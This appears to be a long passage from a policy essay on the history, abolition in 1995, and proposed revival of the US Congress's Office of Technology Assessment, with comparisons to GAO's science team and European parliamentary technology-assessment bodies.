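On June 4, according to Warner, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Three prominent physicists, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the department's own study team had written critiques. Gibbons asked three people to read the paper alongside the department's objections: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. They told him that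 he should not withdraw it, and he did not.

Warner dismissed all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes. A better objection is that Carter, in his acknowledgments, thanked a Glenn A. Kent, apparently the reviewer of that name, for helping with the research. The reviewers were well qualified, and two had held senior defence posts. Gibbons would still have had a stronger case if none of them had helped with the paper and they had given their reasons in writing.

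OTA published the draft without a formal clearance, although an Army official had told Carter that it contained sensitive material. Several senators wanted the FBI to investigate, but it did not, and Kunkle concludes that the charges did not hold up. OTA and the Pentagon nevertheless began to draft a clearance procedure for future reports. Some procedure of this kind is hard to avoid when analysts use secret information, but it gives the drafter a say in when the ratifier's analysts can publish.

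OTA could refuse the Pentagon because Gibbons's job and budget depended on Congress. Taft could only make requests of him, whereas Nixon could get rid of the science advisers who crossed him.

### Was Carter right, and did it matter?

The board had already ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984, and it appeared the following year with a more mixed conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’* reported OTA's finding that no system could protect the whole population. But OTA also found that a defence could force the Soviet Union to use more warheads against protected military targets. It could also save "a substantial fraction" of US missiles from a first strike if the United States changed how it based them.

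This supports Carter on cities and adds detail on silos, where he had left the question open. The confirmation isn't independent, because the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had put Carter on the advisory panel. Warner counted about four opponents of missile defence on that panel for every sympathiser. His count may reflect how he classified people, but a panel that one-sided would have been a poor example of OTA's method.

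In 1988 OTA finished a third, much longer study. It concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real attack, and that programmers were unlikely to produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*). OTA had sent the report to the Pentagon for security clearance before releasing it (Los Angeles Times, *Catastrophic Failure*).

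Congress kept funding the research but gave Reagan less than he wanted. The New Atlantis says that the 1988 report helped Democrats argue for scaling the programme back, but Congress had already cut one annual request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion before the report appeared. Many members would have voted for cuts anyway, because they objected to the cost or wanted to preserve the treaty that restricted missile defences. OTA made the sceptics' case better informed, but nobody has shown how many votes it changed. The reports left many Republicans with a lasting belief that OTA was biased.

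OTA's budget in its best-funded year was less than half of one percent of that single request for missile defence. Although an office this small could not have designed a rival defence system, it could examine the few assumptions the administration's plan depended on.

### Lie detectors and Social Security's computers

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs, or lie detectors, on more federal employees, partly to trace leaks. A congressional committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA reviewed the existing research and did no experiments. It found no scientific basis for using polygraphs to screen employees for security. The evidence suggested that in criminal investigations they detected deception "better than chance, but with error rates that could be considered significant".

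The difference between screening and investigation is important. An investigator tests a few people whom other evidence already points to. A department that screens its whole workforce tests thousands of people, almost all of them innocent, so even a modest error rate will wrongly implicate many of them. If 10 out of 10,000 employees were spies, for example, and the test was right 90 percent of the time, it would flag 9 spies and 999 innocent people. (These figures are only an illustration and do not come from OTA.)

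Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988, "based in no small part" on OTA's findings, according to The New Atlantis. That seems plausible, but the law came five years after the study and mostly restricts private employers. It exempts federal agencies, so the executive branch, whose plans the study had questioned, could still test its own employees.

OTA's review of the Social Security Administration's computer plan more closely resembles checking a drafter's plan. The agency wanted to replace its mainframes with more than $1 billion of new equipment over five years. The General Accounting Office had already pointed out several potential problems, and Congress asked OTA for its own judgment. In 1994 OTA reported that the upgrade was sound in itself, but that the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its service to the public.

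That answer was more useful than a yes or no because it assessed the equipment separately from the reasons for buying it. A committee that had heard only about the equipment might have approved buying something that worked but did little for pensioners.

The New Atlantis says that Congress then saved several hundred million dollars by working from OTA's options. If so, the savings from one report would have funded OTA for more than ten years at its 1995 budget. But the article gives no calculation, and if Congress only delayed a purchase, it saved much less than it cut from that year's budget. Congress might also have made part of the cut because of the General Accounting Office's warnings. The case is good evidence that OTA found a weakness in the agency's plan, but much weaker evidence of how much money that finding saved.

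### Did neutral reports hide value judgments?

Most critics of OTA's objectivity said that it favoured liberals. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, objected to the idea of objectivity itself. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that OTA sometimes contributed to the "misleading impression that public policy analysis can be objective", and so obscured the value judgments in any such study. Analysts have to decide which effects to examine, whose losses count and which options to list, and a reader who sees only a balanced list may not realise that somebody made those decisions.

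He has a point even where the technical work is good. Carter's first conclusion was about a near-perfect shield, which he defined as one that limited an attack on American society to about 100 megatons. A supporter of missile defence might have started with the defence of missile silos, and the same physics would then have led to a more encouraging first conclusion. Other findings, such as how long a rocket burns, do not depend on values in this way, and members of Congress benefit from agreeing on them before they argue about policy.

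Former OTA staff defended their record mainly by pointing to the number of people they had consulted. One called it "outrageous" to say that citizens had no part in the work, and described the process as "nothing if not participatory". Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had tried to save OTA, writes in *In Memoriam* (1995) that nearly 15,000 people took part in a study of offshore energy that OTA began in 1975, and that about 800 African farmers and herders contributed to an evaluation of a development foundation. He does not say what these people were asked or whether their answers changed the findings.

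Another former staff member, Fred Wood, was more guarded. He called participation by organised groups a "bedrock" principle, but said it took a lot of time and could still fall short of a fair balance. Organised groups are also only part of the public. A trade association can send someone to three panel meetings in Washington much more easily than people who have never met and do not yet know that a technology will affect them.

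Even very wide consultation would answer only part of Sclove's objection. It brings more people's values into a study, but readers can't tell which conclusions depend on those values unless the analysts say so. Carter did this to some extent when he wrote that a near-perfect defence was chiefly a technical question, while the case for a limited one required a "complex and subjective balancing of goals and risks". Members who read this knew which part of the argument they could reasonably leave to a physicist and which part they had to decide themselves.

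## Why did Congress abolish the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995?

OTA was under pressure even before the election that led to its abolition. In 1993, while its board was looking for a successor to Gibbons, members warned Roger Herdman, the physician who got the job, that money would be tighter and reports would have to come out faster. The New Atlantis reports that he reorganised the office and cut the number of managers. A few conservatives in Congress tried and failed to end OTA's funding that year.

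In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in four decades. They had promised in their programme, the Contract with America, to cut what Congress spent on itself, and the new House majority soon cut committee staff by a third. The House never formally appointed its six members of OTA's board, so the senators on the board governed the office alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. It was the House's turn to provide the chairman, and Leary reports that the post would have gone to Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who later led the effort to save the office.

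### From the House floor to the conference room

The House Appropriations Committee left OTA out of its bill to fund Congress for fiscal year 1996. When Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, presented it on June 21, he said that CRS or GAO staff could study science policy, or that Congress could hire scientific organisations to do it (Congressional Record, 1995). Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, proposed restoring OTA's money. Houghton offered a compromise that would put a smaller OTA inside CRS, with $15 million a year instead of about $22 million.

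The House accepted Houghton's changes by 228 to 201 but then rejected the amended proposal by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) says that the leaders agreed to cancel the result and let the House vote again the next day.

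The Congressional Record for June 22 shows that the House adopted the transfer by 220 to 204, although the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA is inconsistent about whether it ever did. About 30 Republicans voted for it, even though Packard had just told them that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it.

The Senate, by contrast, sided with Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill and wanted to close OTA. On July 20, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed giving the office $15 million. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reports that the Senate rejected his amendment by 54 to 45. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a newsletter item for social scientists, reports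 that they agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury".

Members could not amend the negotiators' bill and had to accept or reject all of it, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of agenda power. To save a $15 million item, they would have had to reject $2.2 billion to run Congress. The Senate approved the bill 94 to 4, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

OTA closed on September 29, 1995. President Clinton vetoed the bill four days later (*H.R.1854*, 1995), but the law that replaced it also funded only OTA's closure. Because the 1972 act is still law, a later Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board.

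The timing is odd, because in 1995 a Republican Congress faced a Democratic president whose science adviser was Gibbons himself. By the reasoning of 1972, the new majority needed its own experts more than usual. Republican leaders had arrived with their own programme and were doing much of the drafting, so they may have seen independent analysts as an obstacle. This is conjecture, since the leaders gave other reasons.

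### Could other agencies do the work?

Packard and Mack argued that OTA duplicated work available elsewhere. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who then chaired Mack's subcommittee, had also reported hearing from time to time that OTA very often duplicated studies by the other three agencies. In 1995 Mack cited an OTA report on estimates of national health spending and said it had very little to do with the office's purpose. He had a point, since OTA had taken on some subjects that economists elsewhere in Congress could also cover.

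But two agencies can write about the same subject without doing the same work. One CRS employee who had also worked at OTA told The New Atlantis that at CRS anything taking about two weeks "used to be called a 'major project.'" OTA spent far longer on its studies. Some overlap can also be useful, as it was in the review of the Social Security Administration's computers.

The House committee's budget is a better test of the argument than its speeches. Packard's committee named others who could do OTA's work but did not fund any of them to do it. It held CRS's budget level and cut GAO's by 15 percent, with further cuts planned for the following year. If the committee had expected CRS and GAO to take over OTA's studies, it would probably have given them some of OTA's money.

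Mack also complained that OTA had never studied the super collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the largest scientific projects Congress had considered in years. According to the Congressional Record, Hollings replied that OTA had to wait for committees to ask, and that the chairmen already favoured the project and "did not want that study". He overstated the rule, because OTA's board could also have ordered a study. His reply is a fair defence of OTA's staff, but it points to a weakness in the office's design. Chairmen who already support an executive project have little reason to request a second opinion, so leaders of the legislature that must approve the executive's plan can prevent it from being tested.

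Gingrich argued that OTA was an unnecessary middleman between members of Congress and scientists. His spokesman asked in 2004, "Why would you put a filter between you and a scientist?" A telephone call to a scientist can supply facts, but it won't tell a member whether the scientist's view is typical. After the negotiators' decision, Herdman repeated the original case for OTA to Sternberg in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, arguing that advice from the executive branch or private industry would reflect their own agendas.

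### Reports that came too late

Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". A full study took 18 months to two years and sometimes arrived after Congress had passed the relevant law. Herdman admitted this to Leary, but said that his staff would produce interim reports or testify about unfinished studies if a committee asked. Julie Gorte, who had worked at OTA, told The New Atlantis that it dealt with "termites in the basement" rather than immediate threats. The National Academies, which OTA's opponents suggested as a substitute, regularly took longer to complete their studies.

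OTA's slow reports may have contributed to its closure in 1995 because the chairmen who requested them could lose their committees before the reports were finished. The House is elected every two years, and after the 1994 election every Democratic chairman lost his committee. Most of the studies then under way must have been for people who no longer chaired committees, although senior Republicans had requested some of them. The new chairmen had little reason to wait for answers to their predecessors' questions. Slowness alone cannot explain the closure, since Congress had funded OTA for years despite it.

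### Did Republicans close it for being liberal?

Critics had long accused OTA of a liberal bias. Donald Lambro, a conservative journalist, attacked the office in *Fat City*, his book on government waste. Warner attacked it in 1984, and Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina did in 1988. The New Atlantis says that many leading Republicans and their aides believed in 1995 that OTA was too liberal to keep funding, but rarely said so in public. Some still resented its reports on missile defence, and a few remembered the 1977 dispute over Senator Kennedy's influence.

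A motive that people mostly keep private is hard to test. Packard and Mack talked about cost and duplication on the floor, but they would probably have done so whether or not they privately thought OTA was biased. The votes are better evidence. About 30 House Republicans and ten Senate Republicans voted to keep some form of the office. The ten included Orrin Hatch, who co-sponsored Hollings's amendment despite having clashed with OTA's second director. Larry Pressler, who had requested the 1984 missile defence paper, voted against the amendment. So did several Democrats, including Tom Harkin of Iowa and Sam Nunn of Georgia, who probably did not want to punish OTA for liberalism.

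Some evidence also indicates that OTA had a better reputation than its critics suggested. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, cites a 1993 finding by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, that the office had credibility with both parties. Houghton pointed out that both sides had recently cited OTA in debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement and Oregon's public health insurance.

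Accounts of the closure still cite ideology. The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO* claims that Gingrich abolished OTA as soon as he became Speaker in January 1995, because its facts conflicted with his party's ideology. That date is about eight months too early, and the claim leaves out the House's vote to keep the office. Distrust of OTA probably made Republican leaders quicker to choose it when they wanted something to cut, but it does not explain why so few people were prepared to stop them.

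### Cutting Congress first

Packard called the bill "an important occasion in a symbolic sense" because Congress would apply to itself the restraint it wanted from the rest of the government. By his figures, the bill made up only 0.12 percent of the federal budget. It also ended the subsidy for flags flown over the Capitol and the special funds for the House's beauty shop and barber shop.

OTA cost so little that few people outside Washington would notice its absence, but it was a whole agency, so members could tell voters they had abolished one. Cutting the same amount from a larger agency would have saved as much money but attracted much less attention.

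The House did not need to close OTA to stay within its budget. Its bill was about $26 million below the subcommittee's spending limit, as Fazio pointed out, and OTA's whole budget was about $22 million. Houghton's plan would have saved $7 million of that. Closing the office saved only about $9 million more than Houghton's plan in the first year, because the final version of Packard's bill set aside $6.1 million (Congressional Record, September 6) for the shutdown, including severance pay.

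The closure mostly failed to bring Republicans good publicity, if they hoped for it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, wrote that the press tended to present it either as short-sighted or as the end of one more congressional perk, like free ice deliveries. Still, the wish for a symbol best explains why Congress was looking for an agency to close in 1995. The choice of OTA had more to do with how little individual members would lose by closing it.

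### Liked by many, needed by few

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that OTA survived for two decades by staying neutral. It answered to both parties, so it could not do well by taking sides, as a president's adviser with only one employer can. But a neutral office gives nobody a strong reason to defend it. As Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." A member who wins an argument with help from a friendly think tank has reason to be grateful to it, whereas OTA's reports might help that member one week and an opponent the next.

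OTA's rules added to the problem. Only committee leaders and the board could make requests, which kept the workload manageable and made it harder for one partisan member to misuse the office. But it also meant that an ordinary member could serve for years without asking OTA for anything. Two elections had brought in many newcomers, and most of the House's first-term Republicans barely knew the office existed.

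Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists reached a similar conclusion in 2026. She used a framework by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice influences decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient. Credible advice is technically sound. Legitimate advice comes from a process that treats people with different views and interests fairly. Salient advice is relevant to a decision and arrives in time for it. Cash and his colleagues also found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others. For example, an advisory panel with 20 members who disagree may make a report fairer, but will probably also delay it.

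Goldman argues that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, and that it closed because too few members used it. The sponsors of an October 2026 bill to revive the office seem to agree. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the bill would let individual members request technical help without the board's approval and require a response within 14 days.

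Tudor reports that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, about half rated OTA's work very useful and none rated it "not useful". Staff could praise OTA in a survey without giving anything up, but in 1995 members had to decide what they would give up for it. Packard told the House that Houghton's plan would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, which would have to stop cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings. Mack told the Senate that Hollings's amendment would take another $7 million from GAO. Someone could find OTA very useful and still prefer to spend the money on the Library.

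The benefits of OTA's work were also widely shared. Once one chairman had requested a study, every member and the public could read it. The Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies of OTA reports in 1980 alone. A member who fought for the office would have borne the whole political burden and received only a small part of the benefit, so each member had reason to leave the fight to someone else. Many of the people who valued OTA most were probably gone by then, because it worked mainly with committees and the House had just cut committee staff by a third.

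Goldman's explanation needs one qualification. OTA had enough support to win a vote in the House and 45 votes in the Senate, but its supporters would not hold up other business to save it. At least 39 of the 45 senators who backed Hollings in July voted in September for the bill that closed the office. They had little choice if they wanted Congress funded, but their votes suggest that OTA was a low priority for them. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, voted for Houghton's plan in June. Six days later, in *Congressional Reform*, he listed the shrinking of OTA among the bill's "worthwhile reforms" (Hamilton, 1995).

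### The agencies that survived

The other three support agencies faced the same budget-cutters in the same year. Packard's original bill treated them very differently:

| Agency | Who depended on it | Treatment in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| CRS | Any member with a question | Same budget as the year before |
| CBO | Members who needed cost estimates | Same budget, with more work to do |
| GAO | Committees that wanted audits and investigations | 15 percent cut, towards 25 percent over two years |
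| OTA | Mostly committee leaders | No funding |

Mack said that GAO's cut for the year was $68 million, about three times OTA's entire budget, and that its staff would fall from 5,150 in 1993 to 3,865. Its final appropriation was $374 million, according to Vote Smart's *Appropriations Bill FY96, Legislative Branch*. The head of GAO was unhappy about losing a quarter of his budget but worked out a plan with the senators for doing it. A large agency can bargain like this because it can give something up and still exist. OTA had also offered a cut, of roughly 30 percent under Houghton's plan, but this did not satisfy leaders who wanted to abolish an agency.

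Congress's daily use of CRS protected it. Closing it would have immediately given each member's staff more work, and even members who had never read an OTA report would soon have missed CRS.

A law Congress had passed earlier in 1995 gave CBO a different kind of protection. The law was meant to discourage Congress from imposing costs on state and local governments without paying for them. If CBO estimated that a bill would cost those governments more than $50 million, members could formally object to it. Minutes after the House voted to save OTA, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed giving CBO another $1.1 million for this work. He warned that the law would lose credibility if the estimates were unreliable, and a colleague said it would have "no teeth" without the money. Packard, who had just argued for closing OTA, said he would not actively oppose the increase.

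Four agencies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, since the agencies also differed in age and legal duties. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that the new majority simply disliked expertise, because the majority kept funding the analysts whose work it needed. Members who distrusted CBO's figures still needed them to enforce a law they had just passed, but they could pass any bill without waiting for a report from OTA.

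## Who gives legislatures technical advice now, in Washington and elsewhere?

The members who closed OTA said that Congress could get similar advice from the National Academies. Congress's requests to the academies rose from the usual 22 or so studies per two-year term to 59 in 1997–1998, but fell back to the old level by 2001–2002. The Congressional Research Service, which takes these figures from Peter Blair's book on OTA, finds the reason for the fall unclear. Members may have wanted less advice, had less money for it, or found the studies unhelpful.

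In 2006 Blair, who was then running a division of the academies, told a House committee why the studies might not help. An average study took 18 months, about as long as one of OTA's. Before it could begin, the academies had to negotiate a contract with the federal agency that paid for the work, which often took another six to nine months. Congress therefore waited two years or more, and it depended on the executive branch to fund the study and help define it. An agency that negotiates a contract can influence which question a panel answers, though it does not control the findings.

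### An auditor takes up technology assessment

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, without choosing a subject. Three senators asked for a study of border-control technology, and GAO settled on biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. Its staff followed their usual audit procedures, but with the National Academies' help they also held two meetings where 35 outside experts advised them on the technology, privacy and civil liberties. GAO published the result in November 2002.

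For years afterwards this work depended on small sums and on instructions that appropriators attached to the annual budget. The House refused to give GAO $30 million for a science and technology centre in fiscal year 2005. Senate appropriators also wanted to limit assessments to subjects that the leaders of both chambers supported. This was stricter than the rule at OTA, where a single committee chair could start a study. GAO published no assessments between April 2005 and July 2010, or between September 2011 and July 2015.

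The work became steadier in 2019, when GAO, at Congress's direction, set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team began with 49 people and planned to grow to 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on demand. It had 116 staff in 2021, according to GAO's *September 2022 Update* (2022), which forecast 165 for 2023. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projects 175 for 2025.

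The team may never have reached 175, because GAO as a whole has been shrinking. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that more than 120 GAO employees took early retirement or a payment to leave in a first round of offers, and that about 45 more had applied for a second. Even so, the team is probably larger than OTA's permanent staff of at most 143. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since GAO's team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating costs.

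By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. In 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. GAO has also tried to reach people OTA neglected. Senior officials act as "ambassadors" to members without a leading position on a committee, and staff from 59 members' offices have attended GAO's talks.

### Counting the staff

Committees and members' offices also need people who can use such advice. Published figures on staff losses are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Brookings' *Vital Stats* reports that GAO, CRS and CBO together lost 45 percent of their staff between 1975 and 2015. But it also reports that GAO lost 39 percent over those years and that the other two hardly changed. If those figures are right, the combined loss must have been below 39 percent.

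The first three rows below end in 2015, but the committee figure starts six years later than the others. GAO's percentages are calculated from its staff numbers.

| Staff | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 1975 to 2015 | 4,905 to 2,989, a fall of 39 percent |
| CRS | 1975 to 2015 | Little change |
| Congressional committees | 1981 to 2015 | A fall of 38 percent |
| GAO | 2015 to fiscal year 2025 | 2,989 to 3,556, a rise of 19 percent |
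| GAO | Fiscal year 2025 to 2027 request | 3,556 to 3,210, a fall of 10 percent |

How much staffing seems to have changed depends on the years compared. A 2019 study counted staff reductions at CRS over about 35 years, whereas Brookings found little change since the 1970s. Both could be right if CRS grew in the late 1970s and shrank later. After 2015, GAO regained about a third of the staff it had lost, but it is now shrinking again, so its trend also depends on the end year. Brown blames the current fall on a budget that has stayed flat since 2024 while pay and health insurance have become more expensive.

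The committees' losses may be more serious for technical advice than GAO's, because committee staff request studies, read them and turn them into questions for hearings. Members' own offices can't easily take over this work, because their budgets are fixed and their staff spend more of their time on a growing volume of letters and emails from constituents.

### Briefings from the companies

Much of the remaining advice on artificial intelligence comes from the industry Congress is considering regulating. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings whose message matches the sponsors' interests. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of that concerned AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. For comparison, OTA's last full budget was about $45 million in today's money.

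Some lobbyists have even offered Congress finished drafts. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), which argues for reviving the office, quotes one bill that AI companies' lobbyists were circulating. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member reading this clause needs someone other than the company that proposed it to work out which past incidents it would have covered and whether anyone could have foreseen them in time.

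Companies do not all want the same thing, which helps to some extent. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. An AI developer that wants those sales restricted has reason to point out what Nvidia omits, much as opposed experts correct each other in Krishna and Morgan's model. Companies have no such reason to correct each other on questions where they agree, such as how much legal liability AI developers should bear.

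Two fellowship programmes, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, also place technologists in congressional offices, and Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff. A fellow who works for a member is much better placed than a lobbyist to say what a company's briefing left out. But critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry, and a temporary fellow may leave just as a bill reaches the floor. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good, but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself.

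### The study that did not consider OTA

In 2018 Congress ordered an outside study of whether it needed a separate body for scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit organisation that advises governments, published the study in October 2019. It found that Congress needed more internal expertise while almost every measure of its capacity was getting worse. NAPA recommended strengthening GAO's assessments and CRS's quick answers, and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The office would help committees recruit scientific staff and watch for developments that Congress might soon have to deal with.

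NAPA's panel did not evaluate reopening OTA, because it thought Congress had already given the job to GAO. One member, Michael McCord, explained in testimony that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the office, which raised doubts about whether support for it would last. This is a sensible political judgment, but Congress had asked what it needed, and its past choices are weak evidence of that. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, called for further study of a modernised OTA and doubted that GAO's culture could adapt to questions about values and the distant future.

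The adviser's office does not exist yet either. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a draft bill to create it, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), in July 2026, but was still looking for members of Congress to introduce it. The adviser would direct questions to the right people at CRS and GAO, organise monthly briefings and do extra research only when neither agency covered the subject. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser jointly. Both normally come from their chamber's majority, so a party that controlled both chambers could make the appointment alone, which OTA's evenly divided board was meant to prevent.

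### Twenty-five years of revival attempts

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced a bill in 2001 to reopen OTA with $20 million a year. It had 87 cosponsors but never left committee. He tried again in 2003, and Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, proposed $25 million a year in 2007. Holt and then Mark Takano, a California Democrat, later repeatedly proposed only $2.5 million, to be taken from the budget for maintaining congressional buildings, and lost each time. The House rejected the 2016 proposal 223 to 179.

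Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment came closest to succeeding in 2019. *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) reported that House Democrats wanted to restart the office with $6 million. The House passed a budget containing the money, but the final law left it out. The Democratic representative Mark Takano and the Republican senator Thom Tillis also introduced bills that year to rename the office and open it to requests from every member. Further versions followed in 2022 and 2023, but none of the bills advanced.

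A small appropriation can bring an agency back. In the same year that Congress stopped funding OTA, it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies make decisions. Congress restarted the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million, and by 2019 was giving it $3.1 million. But the conference, unlike OTA, did not have a reputation among Republicans for partisanship, and it could do useful work with very few people.

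### The bill of October 2026

Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. It would amend the 1972 act and rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Takano says Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". He exaggerates, because GAO has a science team larger than most of the offices he might want to create.

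Several of the bill's provisions respond to the complaints that helped to close OTA. The office would be open to every member, with answers due in 14 days, and the board would have to balance formal assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, according to MeriTalk. An annual public report would show how many requests from each party the office had received and completed. Scientists from universities or industry could join the office for up to a year, under conflict-of-interest rules.

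Counting each party's requests would make it harder for one party to take over the office's agenda, but would do little about suspicions of bias in the findings. A request from both parties did not protect Carter's paper on missile defence from such suspicions. Strictly balancing the requests could also push the office to accept a weak one from one party before a strong one from the other.

The two-week deadline also has drawbacks. It would bring the new office's work close to what CRS already does, which would strengthen the old complaint about duplication. It could also take analysts away from the long studies that CRS does not do. The bill's sponsors would probably do better to reserve some staff for those studies.

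The bill's most serious omission is money. It would change the office's rules, but the office cannot open without funding. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the bill specifies none, and the most recent request was for $6 million. GAO spends about $221,000 a year on each member of staff, so $6 million would pay for 27 people if none of it went to rent or contractors. Zach Graves, who has argued for a revival since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent of the old office would now need nearly $100 million.

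In early November, Congress had about two months left to pass the bill. If it does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

### The case for leaving the work with GAO

Opponents of reviving OTA have a better argument now than Packard had in 1995, when he named GAO as a substitute and cut its budget, because GAO has since hired scientists. Brown lists 44 GAO technology assessments, finished or under way, since 2019, on subjects such as fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces and the data used to train AI models. Eight of the titles mention artificial intelligence. The assessments offer policy options, as OTA's did, and GAO already works for most committees.

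A new office would also draw on the same small budget that pays for CRS and GAO. Spending another $6 million on GAO's science team would produce studies sooner, because the team already has managers, security clearances and working relationships with committees. A revived OTA would first need a board, a director and office space.

Congress may already get enough advice. In 2019, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world and found that the main problem was the gap between the information it receives and what it can absorb. If that is right, hiring committee staff who can judge a study would help more than producing more studies. The Belfer Center still recommended both more staff and a new scientific support body.

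The case for GAO is weaker on independence of thought than on numbers. Technology assessment is a sideline at GAO, which has more than 3,000 people and working habits that come from auditing. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that GAO's studies contained few policy options, though it thought Congress could fix this with instructions and money. Kosar calls GAO's science team "better than nothing", but not a full replacement for OTA.

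Judging by their titles, most of GAO's technology assessments describe a technology in general, whereas OTA's studies of missile defence and Social Security's computers tested a particular plan the executive wanted Congress to fund. GAO's auditors do examine particular programmes, including weapons, but often after Congress has committed money to them. Congress could ask GAO's science team to review large technical proposals before the first vote. That would fill more of the gap than renaming the team, and it would not require a new agency.

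### Parliaments that kept an office

Several European parliaments set up technology assessment bodies in the 1980s and early 1990s, partly following OTA's example. These bodies differ most in who writes their studies.

| Body | Who governs it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| France: OPECST, 1983 | 18 deputies and 18 senators | The members themselves, with staff |
| Denmark: Board of Technology, 1986 | A board separate from parliament | Staff, experts and panels of citizens |
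| United Kingdom: POST, 1989 | MPs, peers and outside scientists | Its own advisers and visiting doctoral students |
| Germany: TAB, 1990 | The Bundestag's research committee | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract |
| European Union: European Parliamentary Research Service, 2013 | The European Parliament's administration | Its own analysts and outside contractors |

France's parliament set up OPECST, its office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, after members complained, much as George Miller did, that they could not judge the government's plans for nuclear power, space and cable networks. The office appoints members of parliament to investigate and write its reports, so at least a few legislators know each subject well and can defend the conclusions in debate. But colleagues from other parties may discount the reports because politicians wrote them.

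It also has the clearest example of influence. In 1990 local protests stopped the government's search for a place to bury nuclear waste, and the office asked a Socialist deputy, Christian Bataille, to study the problem. His report became the basis of a 1991 law that ordered 15 years of research into burial and two alternatives before parliament decided. The office thus helped parliament compare several options instead of accepting or rejecting a single plan.

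Germany's TAB has an arrangement that might have protected OTA. The Bundestag pays an outside institute under a multi-year contract, so analysts do not depend on individual members for their jobs. Representatives of all the party groups on the research committee help choose and supervise the studies. Transformer credits the office with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, published six months after ChatGPT launched. A 2011 study traced how a long power cut would affect water, food and hospitals, and emergency planners still refer to it. Both examples show that the office can take up a subject early, but they don't show that its work changed how members voted.

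Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started much smaller. Donors paid for it until 1993, when Parliament took over the funding. Parliament made the office permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings, which any member can read before a debate. These avoid OTA's problem with late reports and are useful to ordinary members. But four pages leave little room to scrutinize a department's plan in detail, so it is hard to attribute any particular law to the briefings.

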